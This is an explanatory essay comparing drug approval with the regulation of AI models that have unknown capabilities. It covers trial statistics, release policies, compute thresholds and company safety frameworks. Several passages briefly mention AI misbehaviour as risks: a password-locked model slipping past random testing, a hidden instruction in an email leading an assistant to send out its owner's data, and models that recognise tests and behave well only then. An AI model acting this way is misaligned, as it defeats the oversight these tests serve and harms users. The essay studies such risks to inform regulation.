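These three drugs are famous because their stories are striking, so they are a poor guide to how often drugs gain new uses. Pesheva reports in *Researchers Harness AI to Repurpose Existing Drugs for Treatment of Rare Diseases*, a Harvard Medical School article, that nearly 30 percent of FDA-approved drugs have gained at least one more approved use since their first approval, and many have gained dozens. This figure can include uses that were expected, since a company may plan from the start to test a cancer drug on a second cancer. But it leaves out "off-label" uses, where doctors prescribe a drug for a condition that the FDA hasn't approved it for.

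### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose that a drug causes some otherwise unknown harm in a share p of patients. The chance that a trial of n patients includes no case is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians set this chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

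By the rule of three, if nobody in a trial of n patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. A trial of 3,000 patients with no cases therefore can't rule out a harm that affects almost one patient in 1,000. Rarer harms will usually not appear in a trial of that size.

| True rate of harm | Chance that a trial of 3,000 sees no case |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
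| 1 in 3,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% |

If 20 million people then take the drug, a harm to one in 10,000 will affect 2,000 of them.

The rule wouldn't have helped with rofecoxib, because older people have heart attacks even without the drug. The harm wasn't very rare. In the later trial, the drug added about one event a year for every 140 people taking it. Researchers needed a comparison group and enough time to detect this, since the difference between the groups became clear only after 18 months.

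A company can use the rule of three on a model if it tests a representative sample of requests. For example, it could give a new model 3,000 requests chosen at random from those users made last month, and check every answer. If none is dangerous, the company can be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 answers would be, as long as people keep making similar requests. At 100 million requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean almost 100,000 dangerous answers a day.

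But this measures only what the model tends to do. Someone who wants a dangerous ability will write requests that look nothing like last month's. A password-locked model would pass, since none of the 3,000 requests would contain the password. People can also keep trying until a request works, whereas patients don't keep taking a drug in order to be harmed by it. If a request works once in 10,000 attempts, someone who makes 30,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of success.

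Drug trials have a milder form of the same problem. The people who take a medicine later may be older or sicker than those in the trial, or pregnant. A trial of thalidomide in men would have shown nothing about birth defects, however many men took part.

### Matching the parts

Drugs and AI are most often compared because people can observe the effects of both without understanding how they come about. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt called complex drugs "similar to black-box algorithms" in *An FDA for Algorithms*, which the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes. Merlin Stein, an Oxford researcher, made much the same point about foundation models in an interview with Hendrix for *An FDA for AI?* (2023).

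In the comparison with drugs, the training objective corresponds to the target, because it is what developers choose. An ability that nobody planned can still come from that objective, much as sildenafil causes erections by blocking the enzyme it was meant to block. GPT-3's arithmetic is an example, since adding helps to predict text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a better example of an off-target effect, because answering "distribute" when someone asks for that word doesn't help with prediction.

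| Drugs | AI models |
|---|---|
| A target, such as PDE5 | A training objective, such as predicting the next token |
| An unexpected result of acting on the target | An unplanned ability that helps with the objective, such as addition |
| An off-target effect, such as blue-tinted vision | A by-product that doesn't help, such as a glitch token |
| Giving the same drug for a new disease | Giving the same model a new kind of prompt |
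| Changing the molecule | Fine-tuning |

Sheskin found a new use for thalidomide without changing the drug, and users found a new use for GPT-3 without changing its weights when they led it through arithmetic one step at a time. Fine-tuning is more like modifying thalidomide to make lenalidomide, another myeloma drug. A fine-tuned model's score doesn't establish what the original model could do, just as lenalidomide's effects are only partial evidence about thalidomide's.

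The comparison with drugs is weakest when it comes to the target. A chemist can target a single enzyme, such as PDE5, but a developer who trains a model to predict text is in effect targeting everything that helps predict text. Surprises should therefore be much more common in general-purpose models than in drugs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A sildenafil tablet made this year contains the same molecule as one from 1998, so doctors can draw on decades of experience with it. But AI developers keep changing their models, and customers add tools and fine-tuning of their own. These changes can greatly improve a model, so a safety test of the original may be of little use in judging the improved version.

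*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) describes a basic difficulty in deciding what counts as a product. Drug regulators depend on statistics from thousands of patients who have taken the same product. If a regulator counts every adaptation of an AI model as a new product, it may have far too many to examine, but if it counts only the original, dangerous adaptations can escape review. Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, considers the reply that AI testers work more like bank regulators, who look for weaknesses with stress tests, and so need less of this statistical evidence. But he knows of no financial regulator that makes a stress test a condition for releasing a product.

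Pharmacologists also have a list of what to look for. They know that many drugs strain the liver, for example, and have standard ways of measuring the damage. If the possible harms are separate events $A_1, A_2, \dots$, the overall risk is their sum:

$$P(\text{any harm}) = P(A_1) + P(A_2) + \dots$$

Nobody can complete this sum for a model without a list of its possible harms. Carpenter notes that medicine took a century or more to build its list and suggests that AI regulators may have to spend as much effort imagining what could go wrong as estimating how likely it is.

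A list also helps researchers find good surprises. Pesheva describes TxGNN, an AI system from Harvard that compares nearly 8,000 medicines with 17,080 diseases to find new uses and likely side effects. A computer can go through all of the roughly 137 million pairs. No similar list exists of the things people might ask a language model to do.

Drugs and models also differ in whom deliberate misuse harms. Someone who takes too much of a painkiller usually harms themselves, but someone who uses a model to break into computers harms other people. Such a person also has a strong reason to search for abilities that the developer missed, so an ability that ordinary users would almost never come across can still do a great deal of damage.

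Models also spread faster than drugs. A company has to manufacture and ship each tablet, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy them in hours. If the weights are public, nobody can recall them. A model that runs only on its developer's computers is easier to withdraw than a drug, since the developer can switch it off for everyone at once, but the developer can't undo what people have already done with it.

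### Approval before release

American law didn't always require companies to test drugs before selling them. Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* tells how an untested medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed patients whose doctors had prescribed it in good faith. It killed more than 100 people in 1937, and basic tests would have shown that it was poisonous. The next year, Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before companies could market them.

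The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) proposes something similar for foundation models. The institute, a British research organisation, interviewed 20 experts and compared these models with Class III medical devices, the FDA's highest risk category. It concluded that the models are at least as complex as these devices and may pose risks just as severe. Its main proposal is that developers should need approval before releasing a model. They would have to show that the model is safe, with outside audits as part of the evidence, and regulators would continue to monitor it after release.

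Connor Dunlop, who wrote the report with Stein, told Hendrix that it matters who bears the burden of proof. The British government's AI Safety Institute had secured early access to new models but had to find the dangers itself. Under the FDA's system, the company has to do that work and convince the regulator.

AI Now, a research institute in New York, took up the same comparison in 2024 and was more doubtful. It calls an "FDA for AI" a "blunt metaphor" and thinks the approach fits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. A regulator can check whether a program that reads X-rays is safe and effective. For a general model, the regulator would have to identify all the possible harms in advance, which may be impossible. This is a good argument, but approving an application doesn't always determine how people will use it, as the players of AI Dungeon showed.

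The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts part of this criticism, acknowledging that the FDA's methods may not fully deal with unexpected capabilities because medical devices have narrow uses. Stein added that these methods work mainly for risks that clinical trials can reveal.

### The dispute in 2026

In 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering allowing advanced models to be released only once they had been "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug", according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing the idea. The White House soon played this down. In July Sriram Krishnan, its departing AI adviser, told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI." He said a central agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

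Only weeks earlier, the same government had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and had paused the launch of an OpenAI model. It did so without a standing procedure setting out what evidence companies needed. By late July it was close to finishing a voluntary system for reviewing models before release, though it wasn't clear how voluntary the system would be, according to Hess (2026), *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*.

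Geoffrey Hinton, whose small networks of 1986 had learned about family trees, called for FDA-style approval of AI on a podcast on 6 October. He said that a drug company has to persuade the FDA that its product is safe, which takes a lot of work and about a billion dollars, and that AI companies should have to do at least as much (IT之家, *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). He also guessed that the situation would get much worse in a year or two. A recent closed briefing for US senators had left him slightly more hopeful, though he pointed out that the senators who came were the ones already worried about AI (虎嗅网, *Hinton最新访谈*, 2026).

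Other proposals follow models from finance instead of medicine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July that the industry and the administration might agree on a body like FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Members of Congress also have bills.

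### How good are the arguments?

The best argument for requiring approval is that it makes companies study their products. Carpenter explains that a company will run more experiments if the regulator demands more evidence than the company would want for itself. It also has reason to be honest about the results, because its future profits depend on getting the next product approved. AI Now adds that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to research them before selling them. A regulator doesn't need a full explanation of how a drug works if it has good evidence of what the drug does to patients. The FDA approved thalidomide on such evidence 12 years before anyone identified cereblon, the protein it binds to. A regulator could likewise demand thorough attempts to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, without waiting for researchers to understand its weights.

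Dunlop argues that a wide release is very hard to reverse if something goes wrong, so it makes sense to test the model first and release it slowly.

The best argument against requiring approval for AI models is that delay also kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978, according to the essay, which cites estimates that delays with such drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. Officials get blamed for harm from drugs they approve but not for deaths among patients still waiting, so they tend to be too cautious. Delaying an AI model could slow progress in every field at once.

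Some of this is less damaging than it looks. American doctors may prescribe drugs off-label, so many patients could get propranolol for angina before 1978. The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months a model stays in use, but most of those years go into research and trials, and the FDA's review usually takes about a year. Even so, a one-year review would be far too slow for a model that stays in use for 15 months. The review would have to take weeks, and reviewers would find less in that time.

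Cost is harder to judge. The essay warns that large companies can afford lawyers and long delays, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. Stein cites an estimate that complying with the European Union's AI law would add less than 2 percent to the cost of the riskiest models, but that law requires less than the approval system Stein wants. Dunlop thinks computing may be so expensive that only a few companies could build such models anyway. The essay also argues that requiring permission to release a model may violate the US Constitution, because models produce speech.

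The two sides are closer on early access than their slogans suggest. Dunlop wants researchers to get models before the public does, and according to the essay, it is reasonable for people who defend computer systems to get them first. Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos Preview. Similarly, dying patients can sometimes get a drug before the FDA has approved it.

Requiring approval before release is of limited use for abilities that nobody has thought to test, so regulators would have to rely on reports from users, as they do for rare side effects of drugs. AI Now warns that the FDA is weakest after a product's release. Its power over a company comes mostly from being able to keep a product off the market, and drops sharply once the product is on sale.

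## How unknown capabilities changed ideas about controlling AI

Safety engineers usually start from what a machine is supposed to do. They can't do this with a model whose abilities people discover only after training. Between 2021 and 2023, several research groups therefore began to ask how to control a system without a full list of what it can do. They disagreed about whether to test models longer before release, release them slowly, or put most of the safeguards outside the model.

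### From engineering to something like biology

In Communications of the ACM (2022), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote that computer scientists had long hoped to make programs "correct by construction", so that the design guarantees that a program does what it should. Nobody can do this for a large trained model, because no design specifies its abilities. Kambhampati thought AI was becoming an "ersatz natural science", in which researchers observe a model, remove parts to see what changes, and settle for practices that tend to work. He contrasted this with civil engineering, where nobody would celebrate finding that a bridge could do something it wasn't designed to do.

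Like trained models, people can't prove that their decisions are correct, even in medicine and the courts, but fines, censure and prison help deter misconduct. Kambhampati asked what the equivalent would be for a trained model but did not answer the question.

The contrast between AI models and ordinary software is slightly overstated. Most programs were never proved correct, and in 2003 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport complained that computing might come to resemble biology more than logic. Still, programmers know what they meant a program to do and can recognise a fault when it does something else. It is also sometimes possible to guarantee that a model's output is correct without guaranteeing anything about the model. The proof checker Lean can check a model's proof regardless of what else the model can do, but this works only where "correct" has an exact definition.

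### One model under many products

A year before Kambhampati's essay, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) connected emergence, in the broad sense of unplanned abilities, with a second trend, "homogenization", in which the same methods, and eventually the same models, spread to more and more products.

| Period | What training produces | What products share |
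|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | The way to do a task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features used to do it | The type of network |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Whole functions, such as learning from examples in a prompt | The model itself |

By 2021, almost all the best language systems were adapted from a few models, such as Google's BERT, which Google also used in its search engine. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the original's flaws.

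Suppose any new model has a 1 percent chance of some serious hidden flaw. If 100 companies each build their own model, on average one will have the flaw. If all 100 adapt the same model, there is a 99 percent chance that none has the flaw and a 1 percent chance that they all do. The average is the same, but in the second case all 100 products can fail at once, leaving no unaffected product to switch to.

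"Inherits" is somewhat too strong, since further training can correct a flaw, and repairing the shared model can improve every product built on it. But adaptation often leaves the original abilities in place, as the players of AI Dungeon found. Bommasani and colleagues also noted that the effects of a particular product with particular users are easier to reason about than those of a model that people can adapt to unforeseen uses. A rule for hospital software won't help much if the danger comes from an ability that the hospital never uses.

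### Three problems

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, built a case for government rules on this uncertainty. They came from universities, research institutes and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and they described three problems:

- **Unexpected capabilities.** A dangerous ability can appear without anyone predicting or noticing it, both during development and after release.
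- **Deployment safety.** Developers can't reliably stop people from doing harm with a released model. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an AI assistant that reads the email may follow them and send the attacker its owner's data.
- **Proliferation.** Models spread quickly. Building a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running a finished one costs far less, and people can publish, copy or steal it.

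Unexpected capabilities make misuse harder to prevent. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for bomb recipes, but can't write a specific safeguard against a use that nobody has imagined. Unexpected capabilities also make proliferation more dangerous. A company that doesn't know its model can help design a pathogen has less reason to guard the weights, and may publish them before it discovers the risk.

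There is good evidence that AI models spread. In February 2023 Meta offered researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. The next month, researchers at Stanford built an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. This is weaker evidence because, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge, such imitations seem to fall short of the original's abilities.

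### Rules for models that could be dangerous

Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules should cover models that could have severely dangerous abilities, as well as models known to have them. Otherwise a developer could train and release a model before anyone had grounds to apply the rules. They didn't think any 2023 model was dangerous enough to qualify, but they thought regulators should assume the next generation might be.

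This raises a difficulty, because somebody has to decide whether a model could be dangerous before knowing what it can do. One option in the paper is to use the amount of training computation as a stand-in, with a threshold of perhaps 10²⁶ operations. That is roughly 300 times what GPT-3 took, at an estimated cost of around $100 million or more. Developers know this number before they start training, and the threshold would exempt small laboratories. But better algorithms get more ability out of the same computation, and someone could take a published model from just under the threshold and train it further. Some of the paper's authors preferred rules that cover any attempt to develop new and broad abilities.

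The rules would apply throughout a model's life. Before training, developers would study smaller models for signs of danger and avoid large jumps in scale. During training, they would test copies of the model, partly because someone could steal it before its release. The results would determine how widely they released the model, if at all. After release, they would run a lighter assessment, perhaps every three months, and remain able to withdraw the model at short notice.

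Unknown abilities matter most when a model passes its tests but the testers are still unsure whether it is safe. Anderljung and colleagues suggest restricting who can get the weights of such a model and watching for new techniques that make it more dangerous. If no clear evidence of severe risk appears within about 12 months, regulators could treat it as safe. Some discoveries take longer than that. Users got GPT-3 to solve problems step by step within weeks of its release, but its glitch tokens went unexplained for more than two years.

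Licences could also entrench the companies that already lead the field, and regulators who depend on those companies for expertise may end up serving their interests. Anderljung and colleagues raise both objections, which deserve weight because some of the group worked at leading AI companies. The paper supports licences only for the riskiest activities, and only if weaker measures prove inadequate.

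### What testing can and can't supply

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) propose that tests examine both what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. They also propose a cautious rule that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it acts against its developers' wishes. Extreme harm could be, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

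With this rule, developers don't have to predict anyone's intentions before taking precautions, but they still have to find the abilities. Shevlane and colleagues list nine kinds to test for, including cyberattacks, manipulation and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. One early test was a game in which a model had to get an unsuspecting person to say a particular word.

Tests for dangerous abilities can miss dangers that testers haven't imagined and abilities they fail to bring out. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Developers might also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen rigged its cars to pass emissions tests. Even if testing is honest, people could use published sets of dangerous test questions to train a dangerous model.

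Shevlane and colleagues therefore propose that developers not only test a model but also limit its access to networks and tools, monitor what it does, and prepare to disable it quickly. These precautions can work even if nobody knows in advance which ability will cause trouble. For example, a company can cut a model off from the internet without knowing everything it might have done there.

### Releasing slowly or holding back

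In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text. In February it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. Larger versions followed in May and August. OpenAI published the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, from the smallest version to the largest. This gave researchers time to study the smaller versions, but it was a weak safeguard against unexpected abilities, because using a small model may reveal little about an ability that only the largest one has. OpenAI also couldn't take back any version once it had published the weights. With GPT-3, it kept the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, so it could gradually give more people access to the same model and end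 that access if something went wrong.

The case for learning from use is that laboratories can't reproduce everything that happens outside them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give an example from medicine. A sepsis prediction tool from the company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice often meant that the doctor had spotted the sepsis first.

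Releasing a model to a small group first mostly reveals unexpected capabilities that many users would find. A dangerous task that only one user in 100,000 would think of probably won't come up in a trial with 1,000 users, and the model may be in wide use by the time someone tries it.

Whether to test first depends on how much harm the first surprise would do. Suppose that a model has a harmful unknown ability with probability p, that further testing would catch it with probability q, and that it would otherwise do damage D before anyone could stop it. If catching it prevents all the damage, holding the model back is worthwhile when

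$$p\,q\,D > \text{cost of the delay}.$$

When p is 1 percent and q is 50 percent, testing saves an average of $50,000 if the damage would be $10 million. That probably won't justify delaying a popular product by a month. If the damage would be $100 billion, testing saves an average of $500 million, which may justify a long delay.

People who favour gradual release implicitly assume that D is small, because the first incident will be tolerable and the developer can then withdraw the model. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that insults its users, but much less so if the weights are public or a single use could start an epidemic. Shevlane and colleagues generally favour gradual release, but warn that even a small release of a sufficiently capable and badly behaved model could be too dangerous. The least reliable part of the calculation is p, because nobody has a good way to estimate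 the chance that a model has an ability no one has thought of.

### If abilities grow smoothly

The dispute over sudden jumps in ability also reached the US Congress. According to CSET, the House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" the 2022 paper on emergent abilities. The Stanford critics had shown something narrower, and they found the measures that showed smooth improvement only after the jumps were known.

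An ability can grow smoothly and still surprise everyone if nobody is measuring it. CSET gives the example of a study by the research organisation RAND, in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. The models didn't seem to help, but preparing and carrying out the study took almost a year after GPT-4's release. There may be a simple measure that would predict when models will begin to help, but finding it would be hard.

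Anderljung and colleagues point out that even in mathematics it isn't clear what counts as nearly right. A wrong answer might count because the number is close to the correct one, or because the model made only one mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Different definitions can lead to different forecasts.

If the committee was right that capabilities grow smoothly with scale, some precautions would work better. A model slightly larger than one known to be safe should be only slightly more capable, so developers could increase scale in small steps and test after each one. If abilities jump, even a small step could produce a dangerous model. Smooth progress would therefore strengthen the case for regular testing and weaken the case for drastic rules against sudden leaps.

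### Putting the controls outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor think most defences against misuse belong outside the model. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people adapted and stayed in control. In their view, a model often can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The same persuasive email can be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, and the only difference may be what the sender does next. They write that building a model that nobody can misuse is like "trying to make a computer that cannot be used for bad things".

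Some people favour improving email filters, browsers and the security of important systems. Organisations that use AI can also give it only the access it needs for a task, make its actions reversible, and install automatic cut-offs. This approach works well when a model's capabilities are unknown. For example, a filter that blocks a fraudulent email works the same whether a person or a model wrote it, so the people who run the filter don't need to know what any model can do.

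But defenders still need to know roughly what kind of attack to expect, and they need time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI could restrict what they learned about cryptography in 2026 because they had tested their models before release. If people had first discovered a more serious weakness with a public model, attackers could have had months to exploit it. Early testing is therefore useful even with stronger defences outside the model, because it can show defenders where to start.

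Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many surprises to come from how people use a technology, which tests of the model alone would miss. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they point out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while widely predicted harms such as election manipulation did not occur.

A sympathetic critic in Prospect magazine objects to the word "normal" because it suggests that AI behaves in ways people understand. The critic's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which gave off-topic answers to most questions for about 24 hours in May 2025. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions, so the incident also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on how companies deploy their models.

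### Can unknown abilities justify any restriction?

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised *AI as Normal Technology* but asked what would follow if it was wrong. Thompson thought AI's risks were unusual because they can emerge without even the developers knowing, and that this could justify "extraordinary" rules on what companies may sell.

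Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), considers a rule extraordinary if it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypasses the normal process of making laws. A rule with more of these features needs a better justification. Kapoor and Narayanan also fear that such rules would keep expanding. Competitors can match a leading model within months, so a government determined to contain dangerous abilities would have to restrict open models, then online access to capable ones, and perhaps even where researchers may work.

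History gives some support to people who oppose restricting AI. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of these controls, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any information online about how to make bombs. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped with a crime.

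Their worry is especially serious for unknown abilities. Anyone can claim that a model might have an undiscovered dangerous ability, and no test can rule this out, so a restriction based only on this possibility could stay in place indefinitely. Even Dario Amodei, whose company emphasizes AI's dangers, complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some people in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. Anderljung and colleagues' proposals partly avoid the problem because they tie restrictions to things people can check, such as computation and test results, and let some restrictions lapse after a year.

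Waiting for proof of harm has the opposite weakness, because even a dangerous model has no record of harm until it first causes some. Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is to make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that the US government has done little of this and isn't good at it. Unless that changes, their approach will leave people exposed to the surprises that stricter rules are meant to prevent.

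Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund research that reduces uncertainty. They compare the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to the risk from the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the matter. Research on AI can settle some questions in the same way, but the comparison is less reassuring for unknown abilities, because astronomers were tracking a single object, whereas testers can look only for abilities they have thought of.

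## Company policies and laws written for capabilities not yet known

Lawmakers usually know what they are guarding against, as they did when they limited lead in petrol because it was known to be poisonous. A rule for the next frontier model has to cover abilities the model may not have, and others nobody has thought of. Companies and governments mostly respond by treating training computation as a stand-in for capability, setting thresholds that trigger safeguards, repeating their tests, and reporting what goes wrong after release.

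Each device copes differently with three awkward cases:

| Device | Dangerous model trained with little computation | Ability unlocked after release | Ability on nobody's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation limit | Misses it | Covers the model only if it was already over the limit | Covers the model but doesn't reveal the ability |
| Capability threshold | Works if someone tests the model | Works if the developer left a margin or tests again | Misses it |
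| Repeated testing | Works if testers bother with small models | Works if testers know the new technique | Works only by luck or through open-ended testing |
| Reports after release | Work if the rules cover the developer | Work, usually after some harm | Work, usually after some harm |

### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk", which roughly means models as capable as the most advanced ones. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights would reach the limit after about 24 trillion tokens:

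$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (2.4 \times 10^{13}) \approx 10^{25}.$$

A developer can work out before training starts whether a model will cross the computation threshold, and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will. The developer can then argue that the model isn't so capable. The Commission can also include a model below the threshold because of its capabilities. This power is meant for cases like the model trained with little computation, but the Commission can use it only after someone notices what the model can do.

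California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets its limit ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The state can't add an individual model below that limit to the list. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but legislators would have to adopt them. A start-up with a small but dangerous model would be exempt from the main duties because both the model's size and the company's revenue would fall below the limits.

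Measures of training computation can miss later improvements to a model. The Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey typically used far less, so this rule would rarely apply to it. Training totals also leave out the computation a model uses while answering, which gives reasoning models much of their ability.

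Companies are considering a measure of results instead. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A limit on loss would cover a small, efficiently trained model that a limit on operations would miss. But Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got most of its skill at contest mathematics from reinforcement learning, so a limit on pre-training loss would have treated the model the same before and after that training.

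### Which abilities the companies name

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all start from a list of dangers. OpenAI still uses its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025) for its most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI's practices meet the laws.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
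|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, automated AI research, stealth |
| When it assesses models | Risk reports every three to six months, plus extra analyses of much more capable models | Before release, and sometimes during development or afterwards | Before a new model's first release, then again if a later version is much more capable |
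| Safety margin | No fixed number | Has treated a threshold as crossed when it couldn't rule that out | Alert thresholds below the critical level |
| Dangers outside the list | Can add them to its risk reports | Looks for new risks and monitors use | Keeps looking for new kinds of risk |

Under Google's rules, a model that reaches none of the listed levels "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". A kind of ability that Google hasn't listed has no level to reach, so it passes by default until Google adds it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objects that OpenAI's approach applies only to dangers someone has named and can measure. This is true, but it is hard to see how a company could write a trigger for an ability it can't describe.

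A company can still act on a capability that its policy doesn't list. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, yet the company held back Mythos Preview because the model was good at finding security flaws. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, critics could have called the release reckless but couldn't have cited a cyber threshold that the company had ignored.

OpenAI's list did include cyberattacks, and the threshold affected how the company developed its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports early evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level. On 7 August, the company decided that this was possible and required its strictest security for work with the model. It had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate incident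 involving Hugging Face, and it kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored.

OpenAI took these steps while it was still training and testing the model. Tests required only just before release would have come too late, because a model that can break into computers may be dangerous as soon as its developer lets it run code. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its existing framework.

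Crossing a threshold also doesn't always oblige a company to stop. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. The February 2026 version replaced this promise with plans for Anthropic and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a company that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. The argument is reasonable, but it means outsiders can no longer treat a threshold as a promise.

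### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met one of its own thresholds "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It added that it hadn't relied on what it had seen in current models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this statement with Anthropic's earlier filings.

Anthropic's policy counts its threshold for automated research as met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seems likely. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if better algorithms and more computation normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, the doubled rate would produce an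 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic compares progress with both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

The words "or expect" matter because, as Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time test scores reveal it. Anthropic had acknowledged on 2 November that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

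The evidence from existing models was close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR saw the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. The day before the November filing, Anthropic published an assessment concluding, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, hadn't met the threshold.

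An early warning is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. The redactions included forecasts for future models. Still, overall progress is easier to forecast than any single ability, so Anthropic has better grounds for expecting acceleration than it would have for predicting a model's skill at, say, designing a toxin.

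Once its models meet the threshold, Anthropic has to get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers them. It also plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by AI systems. It promises to delay development only when it is clearly ahead of every competitor or when all its competitors at this level have strong safety measures that it hasn't matched, but says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

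### How often and how hard to test

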